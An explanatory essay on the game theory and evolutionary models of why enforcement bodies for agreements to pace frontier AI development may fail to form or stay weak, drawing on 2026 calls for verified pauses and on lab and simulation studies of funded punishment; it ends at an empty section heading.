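# Why bodies that enforce AI agreements may stay weak or never form

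## What an enforcement body does and why its existence is uncertain

An enforcement body is an organisation that checks whether parties keep an agreement and can impose or trigger penalties on those that do not. States have founded such bodies for nuclear materials, trade and the environment, with uneven results. No such body yet enforces any agreement to limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Even if governments or companies wanted one, it might not form, or might stay weak once it existed. The difficulty is partly technical and partly about who pays, because a body that holds every developer to an agreement benefits all of them, including those that contributed nothing.

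In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or temporarily pause frontier development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Within days OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a pause, arguing that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause itself. Their views otherwise varied widely,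 and one Google employee signed while calling deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

A shared wish of this kind has achieved little before. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. That is plausible, but a lab that did not want to pause would also have kept training.

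A single developer can also show restraint. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. But a six-week delay probably sacrifices much less than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic had written that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab is ahead.

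### Agreement, verification and enforcement

In an agreement, each party promises to do or not do certain things. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines its mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations, and it leaves enforcement outside its scope. Enforcement penalizes a violation, for example with a fine, a blocked release or the loss of access to chips. Before a penalty is imposed, somebody has to rule on disputed cases, which is why Anthropic lists "who adjudicates" among the things a credible pause must specify.

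In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a form of verification in which every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow and would report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November essay, La Nación reports, he went further and called for enforcement by regulators able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. The voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies has so far been limited to verification. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include an external auditor by the end of December and a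 board committee that reviews compliance by the end of January 2027, but no penalty.

Checking compliance is hard to arrange because the parties being checked own the evidence. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) explains that states fear inspectors will expose weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear inspectors will reveal the insights that keep them ahead. Technical tools may ease that conflict, but someone has to build them first.

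### Two games that look alike

Much of the disagreement about AI restraint is about which game the developers are playing. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below only illustrate how each developer might value the results, with A's payoff listed first. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no party gains by changing only its own choice.

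The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both restrained. Even certainty that B will restrain gives A no reason to restrain, because A still gets more by racing.

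The second table exchanges the 3 and the 4, which makes it a coordination game.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now does best by matching the other's choice. This gives two equilibria, mutual restraint, worth 4 to each developer, and mutual racing, worth 1. Philosophers call this game the stag hunt. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters lose sight of each other while stalking a deer that neither can bring down alone. Each prefers half a deer to a whole hare, but a hunter who waits for the deer while her partner chases a hare gets nothing.

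In the coordination game, A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better only if 4*p* is greater than 2*p* + 1, which requires *p* to be above one half. A developer that prefers mutual restraint will still race if it thinks its rival has a 40 per cent chance of complying.

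A promise from B does little to raise that figure. Even if B privately intends to race, it gets 3 if A restrains and only 1 if A races, so it has good reason to promise restraint. An honest developer and a dishonest one would sign the same document, so A needs verification to tell them apart. In the coordination game, verification might be enough by itself, since A lacks only confidence that B will restrain.

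If the parties in the prisoner's dilemma choose only once, a penalty has to change the payoffs before restraint becomes the better choice. Repeated dealings change this, because a party that sees a violation can respond later. The expected penalty for racing, *e*, is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. When *e* is subtracted from every racing payoff, restraint becomes the better choice once *e* exceeds 1. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty itself must therefore be larger than 4. If either the chance of detection or the penalty is zero, *e* is also zero, and the game stays the same however good the inspectors are or however severe the sanctions.

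An expected penalty of one half does not change the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, because racing is still better in every case. In the coordination game, the same penalty lowers the confidence that A needs from one half to one quarter. A weak body may therefore do real good or none at all, depending on which game is closer to the real situation.

The evidence is mixed on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes governments and companies racing towards human-level AI in the same way. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably do so fits a coordination game. But the essay containing that offer also calls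 the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, which is the temptation payoff of a prisoner's dilemma. The offer also commits Anthropic to little as long as nobody can verify a slowdown.

Some parties may be playing neither game. According to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI and called fears of an AI takeover an invention, while the Chinese state newspaper China Daily described the calls for restraint as a reaction to growing competition from Beijing. A government that prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint faces no dilemma and has no use for an enforcement body. Everything that follows applies only to parties that prefer mutual restraint, and it is uncertain how many of the important ones do.

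### Free riding on the rules, and on those who enforce them

Free riding means benefiting from a common effort without sharing its burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people should contribute resources from cases in which they should hold back, as with pollution. An AI agreement involves both. Developers must hold back, and one that races while the others show restraint is an ordinary free rider. Parties must also fund the body that catches such a developer, and a party that keeps every rule can still free ride by letting others pay for the inspectors. The literature calls this second-order free riding.

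Members of a group can free ride on enforcement because it is a public good, meaning that nobody can easily withhold its benefits from members who did not pay. If inspectors deter a secret training run, every rival of the would-be violator is safer, whether or not it contributed. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) puts the sanctioning apparatus in the same class as forests, oil fields and grazing lands for this reason. The usual remedy for free riding is to reward contributors or punish shirkers, but *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) observes that providing those incentives also costs money, which creates another public good that people can avoid paying for.

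In an invented example, ten parties can pay into an inspectorate, and each unit of money paid in produces 0.3 units of benefit for every party. The group gets back 3 units for each unit paid, but the party that paid gets back only 0.3, a net loss of 0.7. If all ten pay one unit, each has a net gain of 2. A party that withholds its unit while the other nine pay gains 2.7, so each is tempted to withhold. If they all do, there is no inspectorate and nobody gains anything.

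Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, model the problem with three types of player. Defectors contribute nothing. Cooperators contribute to the common good but not to the sanctioning institution. Punishers contribute to both, and they pay for the institution in advance, whether or not there turn out to be any offenders. A cooperator and a punisher get the same benefits and contribute the same amount to the common good, but the punisher also pays dues to the institution, and the cooperator may be fined for not paying them. Without that fine, the cooperator always ends up ahead by the amount of the dues. The model assumes very large populations in which players copy whoever is doing better. Under these conditions, universal cooperation is never stable if nobody pays for enforcement, while universal defection is always stable.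 A population made up entirely of punishers can also last if the fines are large enough relative to the costs.

*The evolution of punishing institutions* (2020) compares such dues to a tax that establishes a police force, with a fine for people who do not pay. The comparison works well for a state that already has police, but badly for creating a new body, because nobody can fine those who decline to pay for it until it exists. Even then, there may be nobody able to fine sovereign states.

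The model does not prove that no enforcement body will form. It describes large crowds of players who imitate one another, whereas frontier AI involves a handful of companies and perhaps two decisive governments, which can all negotiate. The free-rider problem also depends on each party getting only a small share of the benefit. If one government expected 1.2 units of benefit for every unit it spent on an inspectorate, it would pay even if no one else did, and the others could free ride without preventing the body from forming. It is unclear whether any government values AI enforcement that highly.

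### Three outcomes, and what early investment covers

Parties that have or want an agreement may end up with no enforcement body, a weak one that lasts, or a strong one. Without a body, the agreement rests on promises and on whatever each party can find out for itself. A weak body has an office, a mandate and some inspectors, but its expected penalty is too small to deter a party tempted to race. A strong body has an expected penalty large enough to make compliance the better choice, even for a party that distrusts its rivals.

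Early investment means support given at or before the body's founding, while the parties are still forming their expectations of one another. Technology and trained staff matter as much as money, since Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the verification approaches they review still need years of research. Policy proposals already treat such preparation as worth funding before anyone knows whether a slowdown will be necessary. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes verification technology, the government's technical capacity and diplomacy among its seven areas.

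Legal powers belong on the list too. Felstead points out that an effective pause among American labs would need commitment, verification and consequences for defection, but these features would also help to prove an unlawful agreement among competitors. Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued the developers over their alleged understandings about slowing down, Finance.ua reports. Felstead thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, but he sees no sign that one is imminent.

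The last form of early investment is bringing in more founding parties. Each additional founder can spread the cost and make the others think widespread compliance is more likely. The outcome of the coordination game depends on these expectations about compliance.

### Telling lock-in from delay

A new enforcement body may be weak only because it is new. Anthropic notes that the infrastructure and trust behind earlier verification regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, took decades to build. Such delay differs from low-level lock-in, a lasting state in which an enforcement body exists but is weak, and no party gains by acting alone to strengthen it.

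Whether a weak body is slow to grow, locked in or lacking demand depends on who would gain from strengthening it with the technology and staff already available. If any single party would gain by giving it more money or power, support should rise without outside help, and the body is only slow to grow. If no party would gain by acting alone but all would gain by acting together, the body is locked in and will stay weak even though everyone would welcome the joint change. If acting together would not benefit all the parties either, they have roughly the body they want, and it is weak because demand is lacking.

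These cases can look the same from outside for years, but technical readiness gives one clue to which is which. Scher and Thiergart say that international inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, given physical access. If governments with an agreement in force still refused that access, immature technology could not be the explanation. Delay also does harm. Felstead cites a finding by the evaluation institute METR that the length of software task an AI system can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. If that pace held, a body set up three years late would face systems for which that length had doubled nine more times.

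If "restrain" means paying full dues and "race" means paying a token amount, the two payoff tables also show whether a joint effort to strengthen a weak body would last. In both games the parties can be stuck with a payoff of 1 each, and all would gain by moving to full dues together. In the coordination game the move would last, because a party that then cut its dues would fall from 4 to 3. In the prisoner's dilemma the first party to cut its dues would rise from 3 to 4, so the body would become weak again as soon as the pressure to pay eased. Early investment can have a lasting effect only if something about the body makes paying worthwhile once enough others pay.

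## How a minimum level of support creates two lasting outcomes

Paying for an enforcement body can become worthwhile once enough others pay, if each new payer reduces what the others owe and the body starts fining people only when it has enough money to operate. Ishikawa and Fontanari's model of defectors, cooperators and punishers has both features. The punishers pay dues and leave the punishing to the body, so "funders" is a clearer name for them.

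### The model step by step

Players meet in groups drawn at random from a much larger population. Every cooperator and every funder contributes an amount *c* to the common good. Each contribution is multiplied by a factor greater than one and split equally among the other members of the group. In an AI agreement, *c* would stand for whatever a developer gives up by holding back.

The enforcement body operates only when the share of funders in the group is at least *z*₀, the formation threshold. Below the threshold, each funder pays the full funding cost *g* and gets nothing for the money. Once funders reach the threshold, they split a fixed total bill, so each pays *g* × *z*₀/*z*, where *z* is the actual share of funders. The body then fines each defector *b* and each cooperator a smaller amount *ab*, where *a* is between 0 and 1.

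All three types receive, on average, the same benefit from other people's contributions, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In very large groups, the remaining costs and fines are as follows.

| | Body not operating (*z* below *z*₀) | Body operating (*z* above *z*₀) |
|---|---|---|
| **Defector** | 0 | −*b* |
| **Cooperator** | −*c* | −*c* − *ab* |
| **Funder** | −*c* − *g* | −*c* − *g* × *z*₀/*z* |

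From time to time, a player compares payoffs with a random member of the population and may copy that member if their payoff is higher. Copying is more likely when the gap is larger, so types that earn more than average become more common.

In a population made up only of funders, keeping the rules costs each funder *c* and dues cost *gz*₀. The population lasts if two conditions hold. A funder who stopped paying dues but still kept the rules would save *gz*₀ and pay a fine of *ab*, so *gz*₀ must be less than *ab*. A funder who did neither would save *c* + *gz*₀ and pay a fine of *b*, so *c* + *gz*₀ must be less than *b*.

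Universal defection lasts whatever the parameter values. A lone cooperator among defectors loses *c*, and a lone funder loses *c* + *g*, because one funder cannot get the body started. With no body to collect the fine *b*, raising it from 2 to 2,000 would change neither loss.

### A body that operates while its support decays

Suppose that *c* = 1, *g* = 1.5, *b* = 2, *ab* = 1.8 and *z*₀ = 0.3, and that everyone starts as either a funder or a defector. The two types then have the following payoffs relative to the common payoff.

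| Share of funders | Body operating? | Funder | Defector | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | −2.5 | 0 | Falls |
| 40% | Yes | −2.125 | −2 | Falls |
| 45% | Yes | −2 | −2 | Balanced |
| 50% | Yes | −1.9 | −2 | Rises |
| 100% | Yes | −1.45 | −2 | Stays |

At 40 per cent support, the body operates and fines every defector. But each funder loses 2.125 (1 for the contribution and 1.125 in dues), while a defector loses only 2. Some funders therefore defect, which raises the dues for those who remain. When the share of funders drops below 30 per cent, the body closes, the fines stop, and support collapses much faster. At 50 per cent support, the dues are only 0.9 each, so funders lose slightly less than defectors. New funders join and the dues fall further, until everyone funds the body.

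The formation threshold in this example is 30 per cent, but the growth threshold, above which support rises by itself, is 45 per cent. At the growth threshold, a funder's dues equal the fine minus the cost of complying, *b* − *c*. The growth threshold is therefore *gz*₀/(*b* − *c*), or 0.45/1.

Between the two thresholds, a body can look successful because it has staff and collects fines, even though its support is falling. Outside help that raised support from 30 to 44 per cent would only delay the body's collapse, but a much smaller increase, from 44 to 46 per cent, would prevent it.

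The factor by which contributions grow does not affect these calculations. A more valuable agreement is therefore no easier to enforce in this model, because free riders share in the extra value too. It does affect whether enforcement leaves people better off. If contributions double, everyone in the fully funded population ends up 0.55 better off than under universal defection. If they grow by a fifth, everyone ends up 0.25 worse off, but universal funding is just as stable.

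### What moves the thresholds

Modest changes to the example move the growth threshold a long way.

| Change to the example | Growth threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 45% |
| Fine on defectors of 1.8 instead of 2 | 56% |
| Fine on defectors of 2.5 instead of 2 | 30% |
| Formation threshold of 20% instead of 30% | 30% |
| Formation threshold of 60% instead of 30% | 90% |
| No cost sharing | None, support always decays |

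With a fine of 2.5, the gap between the thresholds closes and the body grows as soon as it can operate. With a fine of 2 and no cost sharing, every funder would lose 2.5 however many others paid. This is more than the fine, so no amount of early support would last. Ishikawa and Fontanari likewise conclude for their model in general that cost sharing widens both the range of conditions under which universal funding is stable and the range of starting points that lead to it.

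When some parties are cooperators, who keep the rules without paying dues, the outcome also depends on how much the body fines them. In the example the fine is 1.8, so a cooperator loses more than a defector, and funders do better than cooperators as soon as the body operates. Halving the fine to 0.9 would create a separate threshold in a population of funders and cooperators, where the funders' share would grow only if it were above 50 per cent. With a fine below 0.45, universal funding would be unstable. Cooperators would gradually replace funders until the body closed, and defectors would then replace the cooperators.

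Cooperators, who obey the rules but don't fund the body that enforces them, can do more damage than defectors, who break the rules. In one pair of simulations, Ishikawa and Fontanari started with funders as a quarter of the population, just above the 20 per cent needed for the body to form. When another 10 per cent were cooperators, funders took over. When 30 per cent were cooperators, with correspondingly fewer defectors, the whole population ended up defecting. By the large-group formulas, a cooperator initially lost 1.6, a funder 2.2 and a defector 3, so cooperators gained most as the body drove out defectors.

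Group size moves the boundary between the stable outcomes but does not change which outcomes are stable. In small groups the number of funders varies by chance, and some groups have too few to punish anyone. If the groups in the example had ten members and needed three funders, the growth threshold would rise from 45 to about 52 per cent. With lower dues the threshold can fall instead, because some small groups reach the minimum by chance even when the population as a whole has not.

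In the simulations, chance mattered most near the boundary and made very little difference well away from it. Of four simulated populations of 10,000 that started almost exactly on the boundary, two ended with only funders, one with only cooperators and one with only defectors. In further simulations, where the fine on cooperators was too low to protect funders, funders never took over, but cooperators often did in populations as small as a hundred. Everyone then complied without an enforcement body, though a single defector could still undo this. Frontier AI has far fewer than a hundred important players, so luck and individual decisions should matter more there than in any of these simulations.

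### Earlier work on funded punishment

The mathematician Karl Sigmund traces the basic design to work by Yamagishi in 1986, in which players pay into a punishment fund before they play and free riders pay a fine. The alternative is peer punishment, where individuals punish violators afterward at their own expense. A fund has the advantage that unpaid dues are visible even when everyone follows the rules, whereas under peer punishment nobody can then tell who is willing to punish.

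Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, describe two problems with either kind of punishment. It is unclear how punishers could become established among defectors and, if they did, how they could stop non-payers from spreading and undermining them. In their account, funded punishment emerges only if players can also opt out of the game.

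In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) find that a few funders never spread by themselves in very large populations, even when players are free to stay out. Like Ishikawa and Fontanari, they find two lasting outcomes when participation is compulsory. Everyone becomes a funder or everyone defects, depending on the initial share of funders. When participation is optional, the unfavourable outcome is instead an endless cycle among cooperators, defectors and players who stay out.

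Sasaki and colleagues then add a reward fund. Some players pay into it, an outside source tops it up, and everyone who contributed to the common good gets a share, with a bonus for those who fund punishment. Players who pay into the reward fund can spread even when they are rare, and the bonus then allows those who fund punishment to spread as well. Eventually the funders of punishment replace the rewarders, the reward fund disappears, and the punishment fund sustains itself. This suggests that temporary support can have a permanent effect. But an outside source must provide the top-up, and the final state is stable only if the punishment fund also fines cooperators who do not pay into it.

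*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) also finds that non-payers must be fined. Its players sit on a grid and interact only with their neighbours. In one comparison, dues were 1, and cooperators, who paid no dues, were fined half as much as defectors. Cooperators displaced every funder when the fine on defectors was 1.99, but funders displaced every cooperator when it was 2.01. The switch comes where the fine on cooperators equals the dues. Under favourable conditions, the punishment fund could stay in balance when defectors made up as much as half the population, but never with even a small fraction of cooperators.

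Perc's result also raises a doubt about the importance of early support, because the fine decides the outcome on his grid. Ishikawa and Fontanari acknowledge that outcomes typically depend on the starting point in well-mixed populations, where anyone can meet anyone, but usually not in models on grids. They reply that a grid helps only if a small cluster of funders can enforce the rules in its own neighbourhood. A body that needs a large minimum number of funders cannot start that way, since they are very unlikely to all be neighbours. This seems right for a body with high fixed costs, such as one that must develop new inspection technology, but is less convincing for one that two or three neighbours could afford.

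### One body or several

If starting a large body is the main obstacle, parties might do better to begin with several small ones. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) examines this option for climate agreements. In its model, a hundred players meet in groups of four. Unless at least three of the four contribute a tenth of what they have, everyone in the group may lose the rest. Players who fund an enforcement body also pay a small tax, and defectors face a fine ten times that tax if a body exists. A global body needs funding from a quarter of the population, and a local body needs it from a quarter of the group.

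When the risk of loss was 20 per cent, only 0.05 per cent of groups on average reached their goal under a global body, compared with 56.6 per cent under local bodies. At a risk of 50 per cent, nearly all groups succeeded under either arrangement. At low risk, the global body appeared useless once it had eliminated defectors, so cooperators who paid no tax replaced the funders, the body closed and defection returned. Local bodies lasted longer because some groups always had enough funders even when others did not.

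These figures probably overstate the case for local bodies in AI. A quarter of a group of four is one player, so a single willing funder can create a local body and there is no joint funding problem. In a supplementary check, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the local advantage held across a wide range of group sizes, although it must disappear as the group approaches the size of the population. Their model also omits any fine on cooperators, which prevents funders from being replaced in the other models. A global body able to levy such a fine might have done much better.

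A newer model, in *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025), gives a more modest estimate of what local bodies achieve. It uses groups of eight, requires at least two funders, and lets the funders vote on whether to punish defectors or reward contributors. Without any body, half the groups succeeded only when the risk of loss reached about 75.5 per cent. Local punishment lowered that figure to 69.5 per cent, and voting lowered it to 64 per cent. Below a risk of 50 per cent, the population stayed close to universal defection most of the time, even with voting. At a risk of 80 per cent, it could settle into a cooperative state in which 52 of 70 players cooperated without funding the local bodies and only 13 funded them. A minority of funders can therefore be enough when the risk itself gives everyone a reason to contribute.

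Central enforcement can also work if cooperators don't have to fund it directly. *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (2018) simulates a top-down institution of this kind, which fines defectors. Cooperation stayed very low until the probability of monitoring reached a critical value, after which a tiny further increase in monitoring raised cooperation greatly. This threshold is a level of monitoring, unlike Ishikawa and Fontanari's thresholds, which concern how many parties pay for enforcement.

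The case for local bodies is also weaker for AI because a pact among three developers does not protect them from a fourth developer outside it. In the climate model, by contrast, each group of four reaches or misses its own target. Local bodies might still be useful as a first stage, since Powers found that sanctioning institutions evolve most easily in small groups and can then maintain cooperation as the groups grow much larger.

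### A few unequal states and firms

The parties to an AI agreement do not much resemble a large population of equal players who copy one another. Vasconcelos and colleagues defend modeling countries as imitators by arguing that peer influence strongly affects how decisions change and that countries, and the political actors within them, disagree about long-term policies. Their source for this disagreement is a personal communication from Portugal's climate commission, which is weak evidence for such an important assumption. Ishikawa and Fontanari themselves think that sanctioning institutions make sense only for very large groups, and that peer punishment or small coalitions suit smaller groups better.

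The two lasting outcomes also arise without imitation, when each party chooses its best response to what the others are doing. Suppose ten equal parties face the costs and fines of the worked example. The body needs at least three funders, and its total bill is 4.5. With three funders, each loses 2.5 and would gain by leaving, since the body would then close and nobody would pay a fine. No outsider would join, because it would lose 2.125 as the fourth funder instead of 2 as an outsider. With four funders, any funder would gain by leaving and any outsider would gain by joining, so the result depends on who moves first. With five funders, each loses 1.9, so all five stay and the others gain by joining. The only equilibria are therefore those in which no party funds the body or all ten do.

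Deliberate choice does change how parties might get from one equilibrium to the other. Players who imitate have to get from no funders to the growth threshold while losing money at every step. Governments could instead negotiate an agreement that nobody pays until enough of them have joined. This makes universal defection easier to escape than in the model, although it remains an equilibrium if the talks fail.

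When some parties can pay much more than others, the number of funders is a poor measure of support. If one government paid 3.5 of the total bill of 4.5, two other parties could pay 0.5 each, and both would prefer that to being fined. The body would then grow with only three funders, which was too few when the parties were equal. It would also depend on that government until enough others had joined to cover the bill. In a later model with rich and poor parties, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics of Polycentric Climate Governance*, again found several bodies more efficient than one global body. Parties may also differ in their influence over the rules, as the players do in *Playing the political game*, where the time needed to reach consensus is a burden.

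The assumption about fines is harder to defend. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, no player can refuse to recognise the body's right to punish, but in reality the most powerful states could. If two of the ten parties were immune to fines and raced, the other eight would each pay about 0.56 in dues and lose 1.56 in all. That is still better than a fine of 2, so the body would survive. But this calculation keeps the cost of restraint, *c*, at 1. If *c* rose to 1.5 because two powerful rivals were racing ahead, each of the eight would lose 2.06 and would do better to pay the fine. In an AI race, a growth threshold may therefore depend less on how many parties pay than on whether the body can punish the leading developers.

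The model also cannot produce a weak body that lasts. Any body below the growth threshold eventually closes, and any body above it ends up with universal support. This is partly because every defector pays the full fine no matter how many others defect, as if inspection capacity were unlimited.

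## How the choice to join decides whether a body forms

Ishikawa and Fontanari's enforcement body can fine everyone in its group, including players who never agreed to it. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, study the harder case, in which a body can punish only its members. Outsiders benefit from the members' restraint, pay nothing and face no fine. The few players work out what the others will do before deciding whether to join.

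### The smallest coalition worth joining

Each of *n* players starts with *w* points and can put any number of them into a common pot. Each point in the pot earns every player *a* points, whether or not they contributed. As in the earlier example of an inspectorate, *a* is less than 1 and *na* is more than 1, so contributing a point lowers a player's own earnings but raises the group's total. For AI developers, contributing everything would correspond to full restraint.

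The game has three stages.

1. All players announce at the same time whether they are willing to join a body that punishes any member who contributes less than everything.
2. The volunteers learn how many they are and vote on whether to set up the body. One "no" is enough to stop it. If they all agree, they become members and split its cost, *c*, equally.
3. Everyone contributes. Members put in everything, because the punishment is large enough to make holding back a loss. Outsiders do as they like, and a self-interested outsider puts in nothing.

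If *s* players set up the body, the pot holds *sw* points and pays *asw* to each player. Each member also pays *c*/*s*. Without a body nobody contributes, and everyone keeps *w*. Members therefore gain only if

*asw* − *c*/*s* > *w*

The smallest profitable coalition has *s* members, where *s* is the smallest whole number that satisfies this condition. The earnings below are for four players with 20 points each, a return of 0.4 and a cost of 2.

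| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Two players who set up a body would each lose 5 points, while three would each gain 3.3, so the smallest profitable coalition has three members. This minimum is different from a formation threshold, because two players could still run a working body but would have no reason to.

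### Why partial, full and empty coalitions can all last

Suppose three of the four players have volunteered and each earns 23.3. If one withdraws, the other two vote the body down, and the one who withdrew gets 20. The fourth player earns 44 outside and would earn only 31.5 by joining. Nobody gains by changing only their own choice, so the partial coalition is an equilibrium, even though the outsider earns nearly twice as much as each member.

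A coalition of all four is less stable. A member that leaves raises its payoff from 31.5 to 44 if the other three keep a body going without it, and they have reason to, since they earn 23.3 with a body and 20 without one. The full coalition is an equilibrium only if the three would refuse to form a smaller body, even though refusing would lower their own payoffs.

Having no body is also an equilibrium, because a single yes vote changes nothing if every volunteer expects somebody else to vote no. This equilibrium is easier to escape than universal defection in the earlier model, where a lone funder lost the dues. A lone volunteer here need not lose anything, because they can still vote no after learning that nobody else has volunteered.

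To choose among these outcomes, Kosfeld and colleagues look for strict equilibria, in which every player would lose by changing their choice. Only a body of the smallest profitable size meets this condition. They note a similar result from 1994, when Scott Barrett found that a self-enforcing environmental agreement may attract only a small group of signatories. In the previous model, support above the growth threshold kept rising until everyone paid, but here it stops at three because players who stay out face no fine.

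A cheaper body can end up with fewer members. If the body cost 13 points instead of 2, three members would earn only 19.7 each, too little to make forming it worthwhile. All four would have to join, and each would earn 28.75. The group would earn 115 points in total instead of 114, despite paying 11 more for enforcement. Fewer members are also needed when the agreement is more valuable. With a return of 0.65 and the original cost of 2, two members are enough, and the other two can stay out.

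### What happened in the laboratory

Kosfeld and colleagues tested the game with 88 people at the University of Amsterdam, in 22 groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. Half the groups had a return of 0.4 and half a return of 0.65. Another 19 groups played only the contribution stage, with no chance to set up a body. The experimenters asked players whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute everything, and the instructions never mentioned an organisation.

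| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest profitable coalition | 3 | 2 |
| Rounds with a body | 95 of 220 | 132 of 220 |
| Rounds with all four as members | 79 | 90 |
| Average contribution, body possible | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution, no body possible | 5.0 | 12.4 |
| Share of possible gain achieved, body possible | 51% | 70% |
| Share of possible gain achieved, no body possible | 25% | 62% |

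At the lower return, the option of forming a body doubled both contributions and the gains from cooperation. At the higher return, people contributed a lot even without the option, and the difference over all 20 rounds was not statistically significant, though it widened towards the end. In the last six rounds, groups with the option achieved 77 per cent of the possible gain, against 52 per cent for groups without it. At the lower return, the figures were 62 and 9 per cent.

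The groups took time to form bodies. At the lower return, one or two of the 11 groups had a body in the opening rounds, and eight had one in rounds 18 and 19. At the higher return, the number rose from four to all 11, then fell to six in the final round, when players had no later rounds to benefit from.

Failing to form a body may also have lowered contributions. At the higher return, groups contributed 8.5 points on average in rounds when they failed to form one, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option. This difference was only marginally significant, and it might have arisen only because less cooperative groups failed more often.

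### Why players turned down bodies that would have paid

Most of the bodies that formed included everyone, although the standard theory predicted partial coalitions. Players expected everyone to join, rather than aiming for a smaller body and getting more volunteers than they intended. At the lower return, volunteers on average put the chance that all four would volunteer at 65 per cent, and the chance of exactly three at 22 per cent.

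Partial coalitions were rare because volunteers voted them down. At the lower return, when exactly three players volunteered, they set up the body in only 15 of 65 cases, although in theory each would have earned 3.3 points more with it than without it. At the higher return, three volunteers could each have gained 18.3 points, but they set it up in only 22 of 59 cases. When all four players volunteered, they set it up in 79 of 114 cases at the lower return and 90 of 99 at the higher one.

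Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfairness. A three-member body leaves the outsider 20.7 points ahead of each member. At the lower return, a member would refuse if each point of that lead bothered them about a sixth as much as losing a point of their own. At the higher return, it would have to bother them nearly nine-tenths as much. Three volunteers accepted more often at the higher return (37 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent at the lower), which fits this explanation.

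But purely selfish players might also refuse, to bring the outsider back. In the working-paper version, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) show four groups in which all four players had been forming a body together until one stayed out. The other three refused to continue alone and cut their contributions sharply. In three of the groups, the missing player came back in the next round. In the fourth, this first happened in the last round. At the lower return, each volunteer loses 3.3 points once by refusing and gains 8.2 points in every later round with a full body, so one such round more than makes up the loss. At the higher return, each loses 18.3 points and gains 13.2 a round, so making up the loss takes two rounds. The tactical explanation therefore also predicts fewer refusals at the higher return, so the acceptance rates don't distinguish the two motives.

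In the case of an AI agreement, governments that refuse a partial body for tactical reasons would probably accept one once they were convinced that the holdout would never join, while governments that resent the holdout's advantage might go on refusing.

One objection among three volunteers was enough to stop a body. If the volunteers voted independently, an acceptance rate of 23 per cent would mean that each said yes about 61 per cent of the time. Most players may therefore have been willing to tolerate a free rider, with a minority blocking the body for everyone.

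### Minimum participation rules

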